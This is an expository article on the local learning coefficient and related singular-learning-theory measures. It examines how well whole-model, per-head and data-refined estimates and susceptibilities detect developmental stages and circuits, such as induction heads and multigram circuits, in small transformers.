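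The definition of a transition matters even in a network this small. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 60 toy models to test whether the time between transitions depends on the change in free energy. Lakkapragada counted a transition wherever the smoothed loss fell by at least 10% of its total drop, a rule under which the constant guess for the sixth feature would not count. The fitted line sloped upward with this rule but downward with a cruder one that didn't smooth the loss curve, and Lakkapragada calls the experiment inconclusive.

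### A less favourable test

In 2026 one author tested the LLC on the same kind of network and published the results online without peer review. The author studied a jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix from about 1.81 to 2.00. Effective rank measures how evenly the weights use the available dimensions, and a value of 2 means they use both equally. Of 20 runs with identical settings but different seeds, only about 25% had a clean plateau followed by a jump. In runs with a clean jump, the LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run.

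The LLC didn't show when the network's features emerged, though. They emerged early, around step 700, but the LLC changed measurably only later, when the effective rank jumped.

A change in the LLC is also not enough to show that a network is forming new structure. In the test, at a sparsity of 0.3, meaning that a given feature is zero in 30% of inputs, the network keeps two features, one per dimension, and goes through no transition. Its LLC still drifted about three times as much over training as it did at a sparsity of 0.7, where transitions occur.

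This evidence is thin, because five clean runs out of 20 are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 10% to 50%. Chen and colleagues found transitions in a similar share of their runs, seven out of 30, but they used specially chosen starting points and a different criterion. The comparison between sparsities may also be confounded. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a related network with 20 features and 20 hidden dimensions, in which features at high sparsity seemed to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension at every sparsity. The network had only been learning sparse features more slowly, because they appear in fewer batches. Two networks with different sparsities may therefore be at different stages after the same number of steps, which could explain part of the threefold difference in drift.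 The same problem would affect the LLC in any network that learns its skills at different speeds.

Grokking experiments give mixed results on whether the LLC shows when generalization begins. *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (2026) derives exact LLCs for quadratic networks and reports that LLC curves track the onset of generalization. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), a network learned to add numbers modulo 53, and its LLC rose and then declined smoothly throughout training, but a count of its internal features dropped sharply just as it began to generalize. The two measures had a correlation of 0.91 over the run, so a high correlation with a finer measure doesn't guarantee that the LLC can show when a transition happens.

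### When changes in different components cancel

These experiments test estimates in particular networks. A whole-model LLC can also hide a change when every value is exact, as in the earlier example of two components whose contributions swapped. The reason is that the LLCs of separate components add up. Suppose the excess loss is $K_1(a)+K_2(b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the weights of two components that don't affect each other. The integral

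$$Z(n)=\int e^{-nK(w)}\,dw$$

measures roughly the volume of weights with excess loss below $1/n$, because the integrand is close to 1 well inside that region and close to 0 well outside it. It therefore shrinks as $n^{-\lambda}$, apart from possible logarithmic factors. For the two components it splits into a product,

$$Z(n)=\int e^{-nK_1(a)}\,da\int e^{-nK_2(b)}\,db\;\propto\;n^{-\lambda_1}\,n^{-\lambda_2},$$

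so the whole network has $\lambda=\lambda_1+\lambda_2$. The estimator adds up in the same way, since it averages the rise in loss and each component contributes its own share of that rise.

Two copies of the toy network, each with its own inputs and half of the data, can be treated as one model. With one copy at the pentagon and the other at the hexagon, the combined LLC is $7+8.5=15.5$. If the training data then shift so that the pentagon network learns a sixth feature while the hexagon network loses one, the LLC and the average loss on the original data mixture both return to their starting values, even though one skill has replaced another. Training on a fixed dataset would rarely produce such an exact exchange, because losing the second network's feature would raise the loss. Further training on new data could produce one more easily, and partial cancellation requires only that some components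 become simpler while others become more complex.

A component's change also has to be detectable above the noise from the entire network. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to the estimate on average, with a variance of 1/2 across draws. With $d$ such directions and $M$ independent draws, the estimate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/(2M)}$. If a network has a million constrained directions and researchers average over 4,000 draws (20 chains of 200 steps), the standard deviation is about 11. A new skill that constrains ten directions adds 5 to the LLC, less than half the standard deviation. If researchers sample only the weights of a component with 10,000 constrained directions, the standard deviation falls to 1.1 and the same skill is easy to see. Real draws are correlated, which makes the noise larger in both cases.

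Most components of a transformer do affect one another, and then the coefficients no longer add. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, describe the interaction by comparing a joint displacement of two components with separate ones:

$$K(u,v)-K(u,0)-K(0,v).$$

This difference is zero if the components are separate. Otherwise it consists of mixed terms, which depend on both displacements. In the earlier example $K=(u+v)^2$, the mixed term is $2uv$. Each weight has an LLC of 1/2 when the other stays fixed, so the separate values add up to 1, twice the pair's true LLC of 1/2.

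Coupling can also make the whole-model LLC larger than the sum of its components' LLCs. One example is the loss $K=u^2v^2$ at the point where both weights are zero, a simple model of one component using another's output. Changing either weight alone has no effect on the loss, so each has an LLC of 0 on its own. But changing both raises the loss, and the pair has an LLC of 1/2. Measuring each component separately would miss this constraint, so such measurements can't fully replace the whole-model LLC. Ji and colleagues find such interactions in the language model Pythia-1B.

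### Why rare skills almost vanish from the estimate

The loss curve misses rare skills because averaging dilutes them. The exact LLC, surprisingly, doesn't have this problem. If a skill matters for a share $p$ of the data, its contribution to the average excess loss is $pK_s(w)$, where $K_s$ is the excess loss on the skill's own data. The weights that keep $pK_s$ below a tolerance $e$ are the same as those that keep $K_s$ below $e/p$. Their volume is proportional to

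$$\left(\frac{e}{p}\right)^{\lambda}=p^{-\lambda}e^{\lambda}.$$

The share of tokens that use a skill changes the constant in front of $e^{\lambda}$ but not the exponent. In the exact limit, a skill used on one token in a million adds as much to the learning coefficient as a skill used on every other token, if both constrain the same number of directions in the same way.

Researchers never reach that limit, because they sample with a finite inverse temperature $\tau$ (which stands in for $n\beta$ in the estimator) and within a limited distance of the trained weights. Consider one direction in which the excess loss is $\tfrac12mu^2$, where $m$ is the curvature. If the sampler's pull towards the starting point corresponds to a radius $r$, the draws have a variance of $1/(\tau m+1/r^2)$. Multiplying the average loss by $\tau$ gives the direction's contribution,

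$$\frac12\cdot\frac{tm}{1+tm},\qquad t=\tau r^2.$$

Ji and colleagues give this formula summed over all directions. A steep direction contributes almost 1/2, as in the exact theory, and a shallow one contributes almost nothing, whether or not the data truly constrain it. For a skill that matters for only a fraction $p$ of the data, $m$ becomes $pm$. The table shows the effect on a skill whose directions would have $tm=100$ if it mattered for all of the data.

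| Share of the data, $p$ | $t\times$ effective curvature | Contribution of one direction | Contribution of 100 such directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.495 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.455 | 45.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.250 | 25.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 4.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

As $p$ falls, the contribution hardly changes at first, then drops almost in proportion to $p$ once $p$ is well below $1/(tm)$, which is 1% here. A skill that appears in one example out of 10,000 loses 99% of its contribution. In Chen and colleagues' network, each feature is active in one sixth of the inputs. With the same curvature, each of a feature's directions would contribute 0.47, so the toy network's favourable results are weak evidence about skills that are thousands of times rarer.

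Hoogland and colleagues used $n\beta=21.7$ and $\gamma=100$ for their small language model, which gives $r^2=1/100$ and $t=0.217$. With these settings, a direction contributes more than half of its full value only if its curvature in the average loss exceeds about 4.6. For a skill that matters for one token in 10,000, the curvature on the skill's own tokens would have to exceed 46,000. This calculation treats the loss as quadratic and assumes that the sampler has settled, but it suggests that their estimates mainly reflect steep directions that matter for much of the text.

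*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a different argument. It breaks the distribution of a language model's data into modes, which are patterns of different strength, and argues that the inverse temperature determines how fine a mode the estimate can capture. At a lower inverse temperature, the estimate captures only the coarser modes.

An experiment by Lakkapragada may show the same loss of detail. Lakkapragada estimated the LLC of polynomials with degrees of up to about 1,000, fitted to 500 points. The estimates fell below half the degree, which is roughly the exact value for a regular model. They may be low because a finite estimate misses coefficients that barely affect the loss. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the twentieth power is at most about one in a million, so the sampler can change its coefficient with almost no effect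 on the loss. Narrower intervals gave lower estimates, as this explanation predicts. Lakkapragada instead suggests that different polynomials can compute the same function on a limited interval, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval. Above degree 499, the 500 points do leave some coefficients undetermined, but only because there is too little data.

The formula may also explain part of the drift in the 20-seed test. A feature is active in 70% of inputs at a sparsity of 0.3 and in 30% at a sparsity of 0.7. If the relevant directions are shallow, the LLC estimate is nearly proportional to this frequency, so the same change in the weights would move it 2.3 times as much at the lower sparsity. That is close to the reported factor of three, although the networks at the two sparsities also differ in what they learn.

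Raising the inverse temperature would make rare skills detectable again, but it would also slow the sampling. To raise the last row of the table from 0.005 to 0.25, $t$ has to be 100 times larger. The sampler then needs a smaller step size to stay stable in the steep directions that common skills create, so it moves more slowly along the shallow ones. With a step size of $1/(\tau m)$, where $m$ is the curvature of a common skill, it needs roughly 10,000 steps to settle along the rare direction, compared with about 200 before. The stronger weight on the loss also makes the sampler more likely to drift towards a better solution when the network is still in mid-training.

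Computing the estimate on the skill's own data takes much less compute. The share $p$ disappears from the formula, $tm$ returns to 100, and each direction contributes 0.495 again. The refined coefficients in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) allow this kind of measurement. The method requires a dataset in which the skill is common, so someone has to suspect that the skill exists before measuring it this way.

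## Five stages seen by the whole-model coefficient in a small language model

Researchers can compute the whole-model LLC at every checkpoint without first guessing what the network is learning, look for changes in the curve, and only then ask what caused them. Hoogland and colleagues did this with a small language model, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls their finding the central empirical result of developmental interpretability.

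The model has two layers of eight attention heads each, and no MLPs. The heads hold about 16% of its 3.36 million weights, or 1% each. Most of the rest are in the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back. Training ran for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large open collection of text. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and used every tenth one for most of their analysis. Estimating the LLC over the whole run took about 200 hours on one GPU, while training the model took about six. In repeat runs they used fewer sampling chains, so the estimates took about as much compute as training.

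### How the plateau method works

Hoogland and colleagues place a boundary between two stages wherever the LLC curve has a plateau. To find the plateaus, they fit a smooth curve through the noisy estimates with a Gaussian process, then look for points where the curve's slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step is zero. They use the logarithm because the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on.

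At a peak or a trough, the slope passes through zero and the boundary is clear. If the LLC rises, levels off and rises again, the slope may approach zero without reaching it. The researchers accept a boundary there if the slope is below a chosen tolerance and smaller than on either side. The stages therefore depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the time scale and the tolerance, but once these are fixed, the procedure requires no further human judgement.

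Using log time doesn't change where the slope is exactly zero, because the slope in log time is the slope per step multiplied by the step number, but it does affect which slopes count as near zero. A rise of 0.0001 per step is a slope of 0.1 in log time at step 1,000 and a slope of 5 at step 50,000. The same tolerance in log time is therefore 50 times stricter at the end of training than at step 1,000.

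The method also merges transitions that overlap. Suppose the LLC makes two equal rises with the logistic shape used earlier for drops in the loss, where $s$ sets the duration, now in log time. The gap of $2.63s$ that gives the slope two peaks isn't enough here, because a plateau requires the slope between the peaks to be nearly zero. If the tolerance is 5% of the peak slope, the midpoints must be at least $D$ apart, where

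$$2\operatorname{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{D}{4s}\right)=0.05,\qquad D\approx10.1s.$$

Since each rise takes about $4.4s$, the pause between them must be longer than either rise. The 5% tolerance is an example, but any small tolerance gives a similar result. A rise that overlaps with a fall produces a clear boundary only if the fall is at some point faster than the rise.

### What the researchers found in each stage

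Four boundaries in the LLC curve divide the training run into five stages, LM1 to LM5. Hoogland and colleagues then searched each stage for changes in the network's behaviour and structure.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in LLC | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | +26.4 | To predict from bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens) |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | +22.5 | Common n-grams (longer token sequences) and the use of position |
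| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads, the first part of the induction circuit |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | +8.62 | Induction heads, which complete the circuit |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |

In LM1, the network learns to predict the next token from the current one alone. Around step 900, its predictions came closest to the bigram frequencies of the training text, only 0.3 nats worse than the best possible match.

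For LM2, the researchers set the positional embedding, the weights that encode each token's position in the text, to zero. This barely affected the loss before step 900, but had a growing effect afterwards. The network also became much better at completing common sequences of three or four tokens, such as "Linux", which its vocabulary splits into "L", "in" and "ux".

During LM3 and LM4, two heads in the first layer increasingly attend to the previous token. In LM4, two heads in the second layer begin to act as induction heads. The researchers measured both on random sequences, where knowledge of language can't help. Also during LM4, the loss on the 500th token of a text falls relative to the loss on the 50th, so the network is making better use of earlier text. For example, it gets better at predicting the later parts of the name "Dursley" after the name has appeared once in a text.

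About 85% of the net rise in the LLC occurs in the first two stages, when the network learns the most common patterns. This fits the earlier calculation, in which finite estimates mainly reflect skills that matter for much of the text. However, in-context learning also helps with many kinds of text, and it came with a rise of only 8.62.

The boundaries of LM3 are a peak and a trough in the LLC. But the LLC rises on both sides of steps 900 and 17,000, so these boundaries may depend on the tolerance. The boundary at step 900 may also depend on vocabulary size. The researchers used 5,000 tokens, a tenth of GPT-2's vocabulary, and think this may have made the plateau more prominent, because individual bigrams are much rarer with a larger vocabulary.

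### The fall in LM3

LM3 is the clearest case of the LLC revealing a stage that the loss curve alone would not. The LLC falls between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while the first half of the induction circuit is forming, but the loss curve shows no matching event. A noticeable bump in the loss comes only afterwards.

The fall is small, about 3% of the rise before it. It is also smaller than the standard deviation of 4.2 given earlier for a regression transformer, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The networks differ, and the researchers used the same random noise and batches at every checkpoint, so neighbouring estimates share some sampling error, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

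Repeated training runs give better evidence that the fall is real. The researchers trained the model from five random seeds, which changed its initial weights and the order of its data, and LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five runs. LM5 was less consistent and split into further stages in three runs, but the estimates are noisy late in training and the researchers draw no conclusions from the split.

The cause of the fall is unknown. Hoogland and colleagues suggest it may be related to interaction between heads. Since −1.57 is a net change, it could also come from larger changes in different heads that partly cancel.

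A one-layer version of the model makes the fall harder to interpret. Its LLC also dropped before a bump in the loss, between steps 400 and 900, but this drop can't be a sign of an induction circuit forming, because that circuit needs heads in two layers. At step 900, both models came closest to the bigram frequencies and began to use position and common n-grams. This is the first boundary in the two-layer model but the second in the one-layer model. The researchers didn't closely investigate the one-layer model's extra, earlier boundary, which may be a false alarm or may mark a change that nobody has identified.

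### A second network, trained on regression

Hoogland and colleagues repeated the analysis on a transformer with 51,717 weights that performs linear regression. Each training sequence contains up to eight noisy examples of a linear function, each with four input numbers and one output. The function is new in every sequence, so the network has to infer it from the earlier examples in that sequence.

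Plateaus in the LLC again divide the run into five stages:

- LR1, to step 1,000: the network learns to predict values near zero, the best guess for someone who ignores the examples.
- LR2, to step 40,000: it learns to use the examples, and the LLC rises.
- LR3 and LR4, to steps 126,000 and 320,000: the LLC falls. The network keeps improving on typical sequences but gets worse on unusually large inputs.
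- LR5, to step 500,000: the researchers found no significant change.

Many of the weights that rescale the network's internal signals shrink towards zero in LR3 and LR4. When a signal is multiplied by zero, the weights that process it afterwards no longer affect the output. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the LLC. Training runs with five different random seeds went through the same five stages, with very little variation.

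The regression network can also be used to compare the LLC with other whole-model metrics. The loss curve clearly shows two of the four boundaries, LR1–LR2 and LR2–LR3. Two measures of the curvature of the loss, its total over all directions and its value in the steepest direction, show only one. The researchers attribute this to the few steepest directions, which dominate both measures. The LLC shows all four, as expected, because the researchers drew the boundaries from the LLC curve.

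Other measurements of the network revealed changes that had no LLC plateau of their own. Early in LR2, the network got better at using the first few examples in a sequence but temporarily worse at using later ones. Its use of later examples stopped improving around step 23,000, while its use of the first few improved until the end of training. Its predictions for unusual inputs shrank sharply between steps 1,000 and 4,000, but it had recovered on moderately unusual ones by step 23,000. The researchers say the results on extreme inputs may reveal additional substages within LR2 and LR3. If these changes count as transitions, the LLC merged several of them into one long rise.

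In a follow-up on the same kind of task, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on an intermediate variety of regression functions. The transformers first behaved like ridge regression, a general method that works for functions they have never seen, and later specialized in the functions from their training data. The researchers found this transition with principal component analysis, which reduces many measurements to their main directions of variation. They then used the LLC to test their explanation, a trade-off between loss and complexity that shifts during training. A test for transitions that the LLC misses has to work in this order, starting from changes established without it.

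### Why the stages don't give a miss rate

Hoogland and colleagues don't claim their list is complete. They expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to affect the LLC enough to appear as stages separated by plateaus. They also expect larger models to change more gradually, and note that the method's resolution depends on the spacing of the checkpoints and the precision of the estimates.

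Even in this small model, a single stage can contain several changes. During LM2, the network learned common n-grams and began to use position. Near the start of the stage, heads in the second layer also began to read the output of heads that would later become previous-token heads. This happened thousands of steps before the induction circuit had a measurable effect on attention patterns or outputs. The LLC curve shows all these changes as one rise. They may not be fully separate, since the network needs position to predict n-grams, but an early-warning system would need to detect the early step towards the induction circuit, which the curve does not distinguish from the other changes.

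The order of the investigation also limits what it can show, because Hoogland and colleagues took the stages from the LLC curve and then looked for changes within them. They found changes in four of the five stages, which is evidence that most of the stages are real. But it is not evidence about transitions that don't appear in the LLC curve, and a network that went through five hundred transitions could have produced the same table.

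The search is a fairly lenient test even for the flagged stages, because a network changes continually early in training and almost any interval of a few thousand steps would contain something to find. The match in timing at step 900 is more convincing, because the bigram score, the use of position and the n-gram scores all turned near the same boundary. Repeating the search with arbitrarily placed boundaries would show how much of the overall match is due to chance.

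The stages are also easier to see in hindsight. A peak in the LLC is recognizable only after the curve turns down, and smoothing uses estimates from both earlier and later checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the evidence for the LLC as largely retrospective and says that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition.

The whole-model LLC still has a practical advantage over bigram and induction scores, because researchers can use it to find a period worth investigating without knowing in advance what to look for. To find what the whole-model LLC misses, they need a measurement that doesn't start from its curve. Wang and colleagues later estimated the LLC of each head in the same model separately and found a circuit that begins to form around the end of LM3, which the whole-model stages had not revealed.

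## The small transformer examined head by head and dataset by dataset

Wang and colleagues estimated the LLCs of the model's 16 attention heads on ordinary training text and on selected kinds of data. They plotted the results against the stages LM1 to LM5, so readers can see which changes in individual heads coincide with a stage boundary in the whole-model curve.

### The LLC of one component on one dataset

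A refined LLC measures the same kind of volume as the ordinary LLC, with two restrictions. Let $v$ stand for the weights of one component and $u$ for all the others, with trained values $v^*$ and $u^*$, and let $\ell'$ be the loss on a chosen dataset. Only $v$ may vary, and a setting counts if

$$\ell'(u^*,v)-\ell'(u^*,v^*)\le e.$$

The refined LLC is again the exponent $\lambda$ with which this volume shrinks as $e$ falls. It is called weight-refined if only some of the weights may vary and the dataset is the ordinary training text, and data-refined if all the weights may vary but the dataset is a special one. Researchers can also apply both restrictions.

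The estimator is almost the same, except that the sampler updates only the component's weights and draws its batches from the chosen dataset. Wang and colleagues set $n\beta$ to 30 and $\gamma$ to 200, and ran four chains of 200 steps for each estimate.

The refined LLC estimates share the ordinary LLC's weaknesses, and a network in mid-training is even less likely to be at a minimum of its loss on code alone, for example. Wang and colleagues can't guarantee the values, but they think the estimates rank the heads correctly. With these settings, the earlier formula for finite estimates implies that a direction contributes half its full value at a curvature of about 6.7, so the refined estimates also mainly reflect steep directions.

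Changing only the dataset revealed little. Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC of the whole network on children's stories, Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts, several human languages and several programming languages. Except on code, the curves were roughly shifted copies of the original curve, with nearly the same stages. Much of what this network learns probably helps with every kind of text, so dividing the text by type doesn't separate changes that overlap in time.

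### Heads that start alike and diverge

The weight-refined curves of the heads look similar early in training and then diverge. To check whether these differences are meaningful, Wang and colleagues classified the heads by another method. They ablated each head by replacing its output with its average, then looked for patterns among the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. Using these results and the heads' attention patterns, they identified two previous-token heads, one head that attends to the current token, two induction heads and 11 multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with gaps, such as "prevent ... from".

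Clustering the LLC curves produced nearly the same groups. In the second layer, four clustering algorithms all separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. Picking two heads at random would have a 1 in 28 chance of producing that split. The match was less exact in the first layer, where the algorithms, when set to two clusters, grouped one multigram head with the previous-token and current-token heads. The researchers chose the number of clusters by eye because the standard scores for cluster quality didn't work well with only eight curves per layer.

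Wang and colleagues also trained the model from three more random seeds and applied the clusters from the original run to the new heads. Most heads were assigned to the right group, which supports the match, although in one run a previous-token head was grouped with the current-token head.

Splitting the network into components seems to matter at least as much as the choice of metric. Ablation scores tracked over training also distinguish most of the head types, and they take less compute than the refined LLC. They distinguish one multigram head with an unusual early role more clearly than the refined LLC does, but one of the induction heads less clearly. One version of the ablation score, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different input, ranks the heads at the end of training in almost the same order as the refined LLC. The total curvature of the loss, computed for each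 head, also separates some of the types, but its curves are noisier.

### Two induction heads inside one stage

The two induction heads are labeled 1:6 and 1:7, giving the layer and then the head, both counted from zero. Their weight-refined LLCs are nearly identical at the end of training. Wang and colleagues expected induction heads to matter more for code, where variable names and bits of syntax often recur, so they repeated the estimates on code from GitHub. There, both heads had higher LLCs than the multigram heads, and 1:6 had a much higher LLC than 1:7. Ablation supports this difference, since removing 1:6 harms predictions involving punctuation and special characters more than removing 1:7 does.

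The curve on code also peaks several thousand steps earlier for head 1:7 than for head 1:6. Wang and colleagues checked this with the in-context learning score, which is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, so a lower score means more in-context learning. Ablating one induction head shows how much in-context learning the other supports. When they ablated either head, the score fell at about the time the other head's curve peaked.

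The whole-model curve rises once during LM4, the stage in which induction heads develop. Even an estimate for just these two heads together peaks only once, at the end of the overall improvement in in-context learning. The researchers had to both separate the heads and choose a suitable dataset to see two events.

### The multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues' most important new finding is a circuit in which multigram heads in the two layers work together. They looked for it because the two-layer model behaves much like a one-layer model until about LM3, so any coordination between layers should appear around then and might displace simpler patterns the heads had already learned.

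To track the simpler patterns, the researchers trained a one-layer transformer and replaced the real next tokens with its predictions. A head's refined LLC on this artificial data indicates how much its weights encode about patterns that a one-layer model can predict. Early in training, the refined LLC curves for the artificial data resembled those for real text. The two sets of curves separated around LM3, when the artificial-data values for the first-layer multigram heads began to fall while those for second-layer heads rose. The second-layer values started falling only in LM5, and less steeply.

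Some of the decline was easy to explain, because the previous-token, current-token and induction heads all began by predicting multigrams and later took on other roles. The decline in the first-layer multigram heads was more surprising, since ablation showed that they remained involved in multigrams throughout.

Comparing ablations at step 8,500 and at the end of training showed that some heads had changed roles. At step 8,500, head 0:7 helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By the end, removing it mainly hurt the closing of brackets and quotation marks, which head 1:5 in the second layer also specialises in. Other patterns moved from the first layer to the second. Predicting "ago" in phrases such as "years ago" passed from head 0:0 to head 1:0, and completing comparisons of the form "more ... than" from 0:7 to 1:1.

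Wang and colleagues then tested the connection between the layers directly by path patching, a form of ablation that blocks one route through the network and leaves the others open. They ablated the first-layer multigram heads, recorded the resulting output of head 1:5, and inserted it into an otherwise normal run. On artificial sentences with nested brackets, this raised the loss from about the point in training when they expected the first-layer heads to change roles. On sentences without nesting, it hurt performance during LM4 but had little effect by the end of training. By then, head 1:5 therefore seems to need the first layer for nested brackets but not for simple ones.

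A second check uses only the weights. The K-composition score measures how strongly a later head, in choosing where to attend, reads from the directions in which an earlier head writes:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}W_{OV}\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert}.$$

Here $W_{OV}$ is the matrix the earlier head uses to write its output, $W_{QK}$ is the matrix that determines which positions the later head attends to, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The scores between first-layer and second-layer multigram heads fell during LM2 and rose together during LM4, when the first-layer multigram heads' scores with the induction heads began to fall.

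The evidence for the circuit is fairly strong because ablation, path patching and composition scores use different information and agree on the timing. It is strongest for nested brackets, since the path patching tested only one second-layer head, on artificial sentences. The evidence for the other second-layer heads comes from the composition scores and the moves of individual patterns.

This reorganization has no stage boundary of its own. It begins around LM3 and continues through LM4, when the induction heads are also forming. The whole-model LLC rises during LM4, and someone who had only that curve and the original list of stages could reasonably attribute the entire rise to the induction heads.

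In some of the runs with additional seeds, the whole-model LLC didn't fall after LM2, so there was no LM3 stage. The refined LLCs of the multigram heads nevertheless began to fall at that point in every run. Similar changes inside the network therefore lowered the total in some runs but not in others, as one would expect if other heads' rising values sometimes outweighed the falling ones. The whole-model LLC fell in all of Hoogland and colleagues' runs, but their estimates used different sampler settings.

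### How heads respond to small changes in the data

A data-refined LLC is useful only if someone chooses an informative dataset. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced a measure that partly avoids this choice by testing a component's response to each token separately. They call the response a susceptibility, after the term in physics for how strongly a material reacts to an external field.

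Suppose a small share $h$ of the training data comes from a new source with loss $L'$, so the average loss becomes $L_h=L+h(L'-L)$. Let $\phi_C$ be the rise in the original average loss $L$ when only the weights of component $C$ move. The susceptibility is the rate at which the sampler's average of $\phi_C$ changes with $h$:

$$\chi_C=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi_C\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}=-\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\;L'-L\big].$$

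The second equality holds because the sampler draws weights with probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta L_h}$, and differentiating with respect to $h$ gives a factor of $-n\beta(L'-L)$. Researchers can therefore estimate the response from weights sampled on the original data, without retraining the network. The new source can be a single token in its context, and the susceptibility is then roughly the rate at which the head's refined LLC would change if that token became more common.

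A network with a single weight $v$ shows what the sign means. Let the average loss be $\tfrac12mv^2$ and the loss on one token $\tfrac12av^2$ plus a constant, and let the samples of $v$ have variance $s^2$. Then

$$\chi=\tfrac12\,m\,(m-a)\,s^4.$$

The susceptibility is negative if the token depends on the weight more than the average token does. Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that the component helps predict the token, and a positive one as a sign that it opposes the prediction. But in this example, $\chi$ is also positive when the token doesn't depend on the weight at all ($a=0$). A positive value may therefore mean only that a component matters less for that token than for the average token.

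Every token in context gets a list of 16 numbers, one per head, and tokens that the network predicts in similar ways should have similar lists. Baker and colleagues applied principal component analysis to these lists, separately for each layer. The first component accounts for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, and reflects how strongly the heads as a group support or oppose a token. The information about particular circuits lies in the small remainder, where the second component picked out the previous-token and current-token heads in the first layer and the induction heads in the second. That component accounts for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second.

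Baker and colleagues also found that susceptibilities correlate very little with the change in a token's loss after ablation. They take this as evidence that susceptibility isn't a redundant measure. The weak correlation also means ablation scores can't directly confirm individual susceptibilities, so the findings need other tests.

### A structure for counting spaces

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed these lists through the training of the same network. They mapped the lists at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900 using UMAP, which places similar lists close together but can distort larger distances. They also plotted the average susceptibilities for eight kinds of token over the whole run.

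Susceptibilities can be tested on the induction circuit, which researchers already understood. Average susceptibilities for induction patterns began to rise slowly at around step 2,000, then rapidly shortly before step 10,000. On the map, induction patterns had separated from other tokens by step 17,500. The slow rise began in the middle of LM2, well before the stage in which induction heads clearly appear, and at about the same time as composition scores between the relevant heads began to increase. This early signal might be useful as a warning, but it comes from averaging over induction patterns, which the researchers had defined beforehand.

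The maps also show a group of tokens that earlier work on this network hadn't described: spaces, line breaks and similar tokens that follow other such tokens. From about step 1,000, the average susceptibilities of spacing tokens began to fall, and by step 9,000 this group had separated from the rest of the map. It later rejoined the main body as a "spacing fin", in which tokens further out follow longer runs of spaces. Wang, Baker and colleagues conclude that the network learns to distinguish spaces by how many precede them, and perhaps to count them. The overall map, including the fin, looked similar for all four training seeds.

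The paper doesn't identify a mechanism for the fin. The structure doesn't seem to depend on a few particular heads, so removing heads one at a time might not test it well. A token's position along the fin could also partly reflect the model's certainty about the next token, which is easier to predict after 50 spaces than after two. The very low correlation between susceptibilities and losses counts against this explanation, but that correlation covers all kinds of tokens, not spaces in particular. The fin also depends on how the tokenizer splits text and might be much less prominent with a different tokenizer.

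The fin forms during LM2 and LM3, while the model is also learning common n-grams and forming previous-token heads, and no stage boundary on the whole-model curve marks it. But the fin develops over many thousands of steps, so it may be too slow to count as a transition.

### Changing the data to change the circuit

If susceptibilities identify the tokens that drive a structure, training on more or fewer of those tokens should change how the structure forms. Wang and Murfet (2026) tested this in *Patterning* by retraining the same small model. They selected tokens by their position on the second principal component, which is associated with the induction circuit, and multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four models for each setting.

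Induction heads barely formed with a weight of 0. Weights of 2 and 4 made them form earlier, and models with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the one or two seen in ordinary training. Wang and Murfet also report that they could stunt the spacing fin and grow a similar fin for brackets and other delimiters.

These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers predicted the effect of an intervention and then observed it, but they don't fully validate the measure. A network is unlikely to develop induction heads if training doesn't reward predicting repeated sequences, whichever method selects the tokens. Stunting the fin shows that the fin depends on the data, but doesn't show that the network counts spaces.

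A second experiment in *Patterning* gave a more mixed result. Small transformers learned to classify bracket sequences from training data that two rules fit perfectly. One rule checks for proper nesting and the other only for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Wang and Murfet used whole-model susceptibilities to choose two sets of extra examples, each meant to raise the LLC of one solution and so make the other more likely. The first set worked as intended, and all 100 retrained models learned the counting rule. The second set made proper nesting more common, but it lowered the LLC of both solutions instead of raising one. Wang and Murfet suggest that susceptibilities, which describe infinitesimal changes, may not predict the effects of larger ones.

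### Hundreds of clusters in larger models

Researchers have found only a handful of patterns in the 3-million-parameter network. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied susceptibilities to the 14-million-parameter Pythia-14M, using 780,000 tokens in context from 13 parts of the Pile. They connected each token to others with similar susceptibilities, then searched for groups with few outside connections and found 510 clusters.

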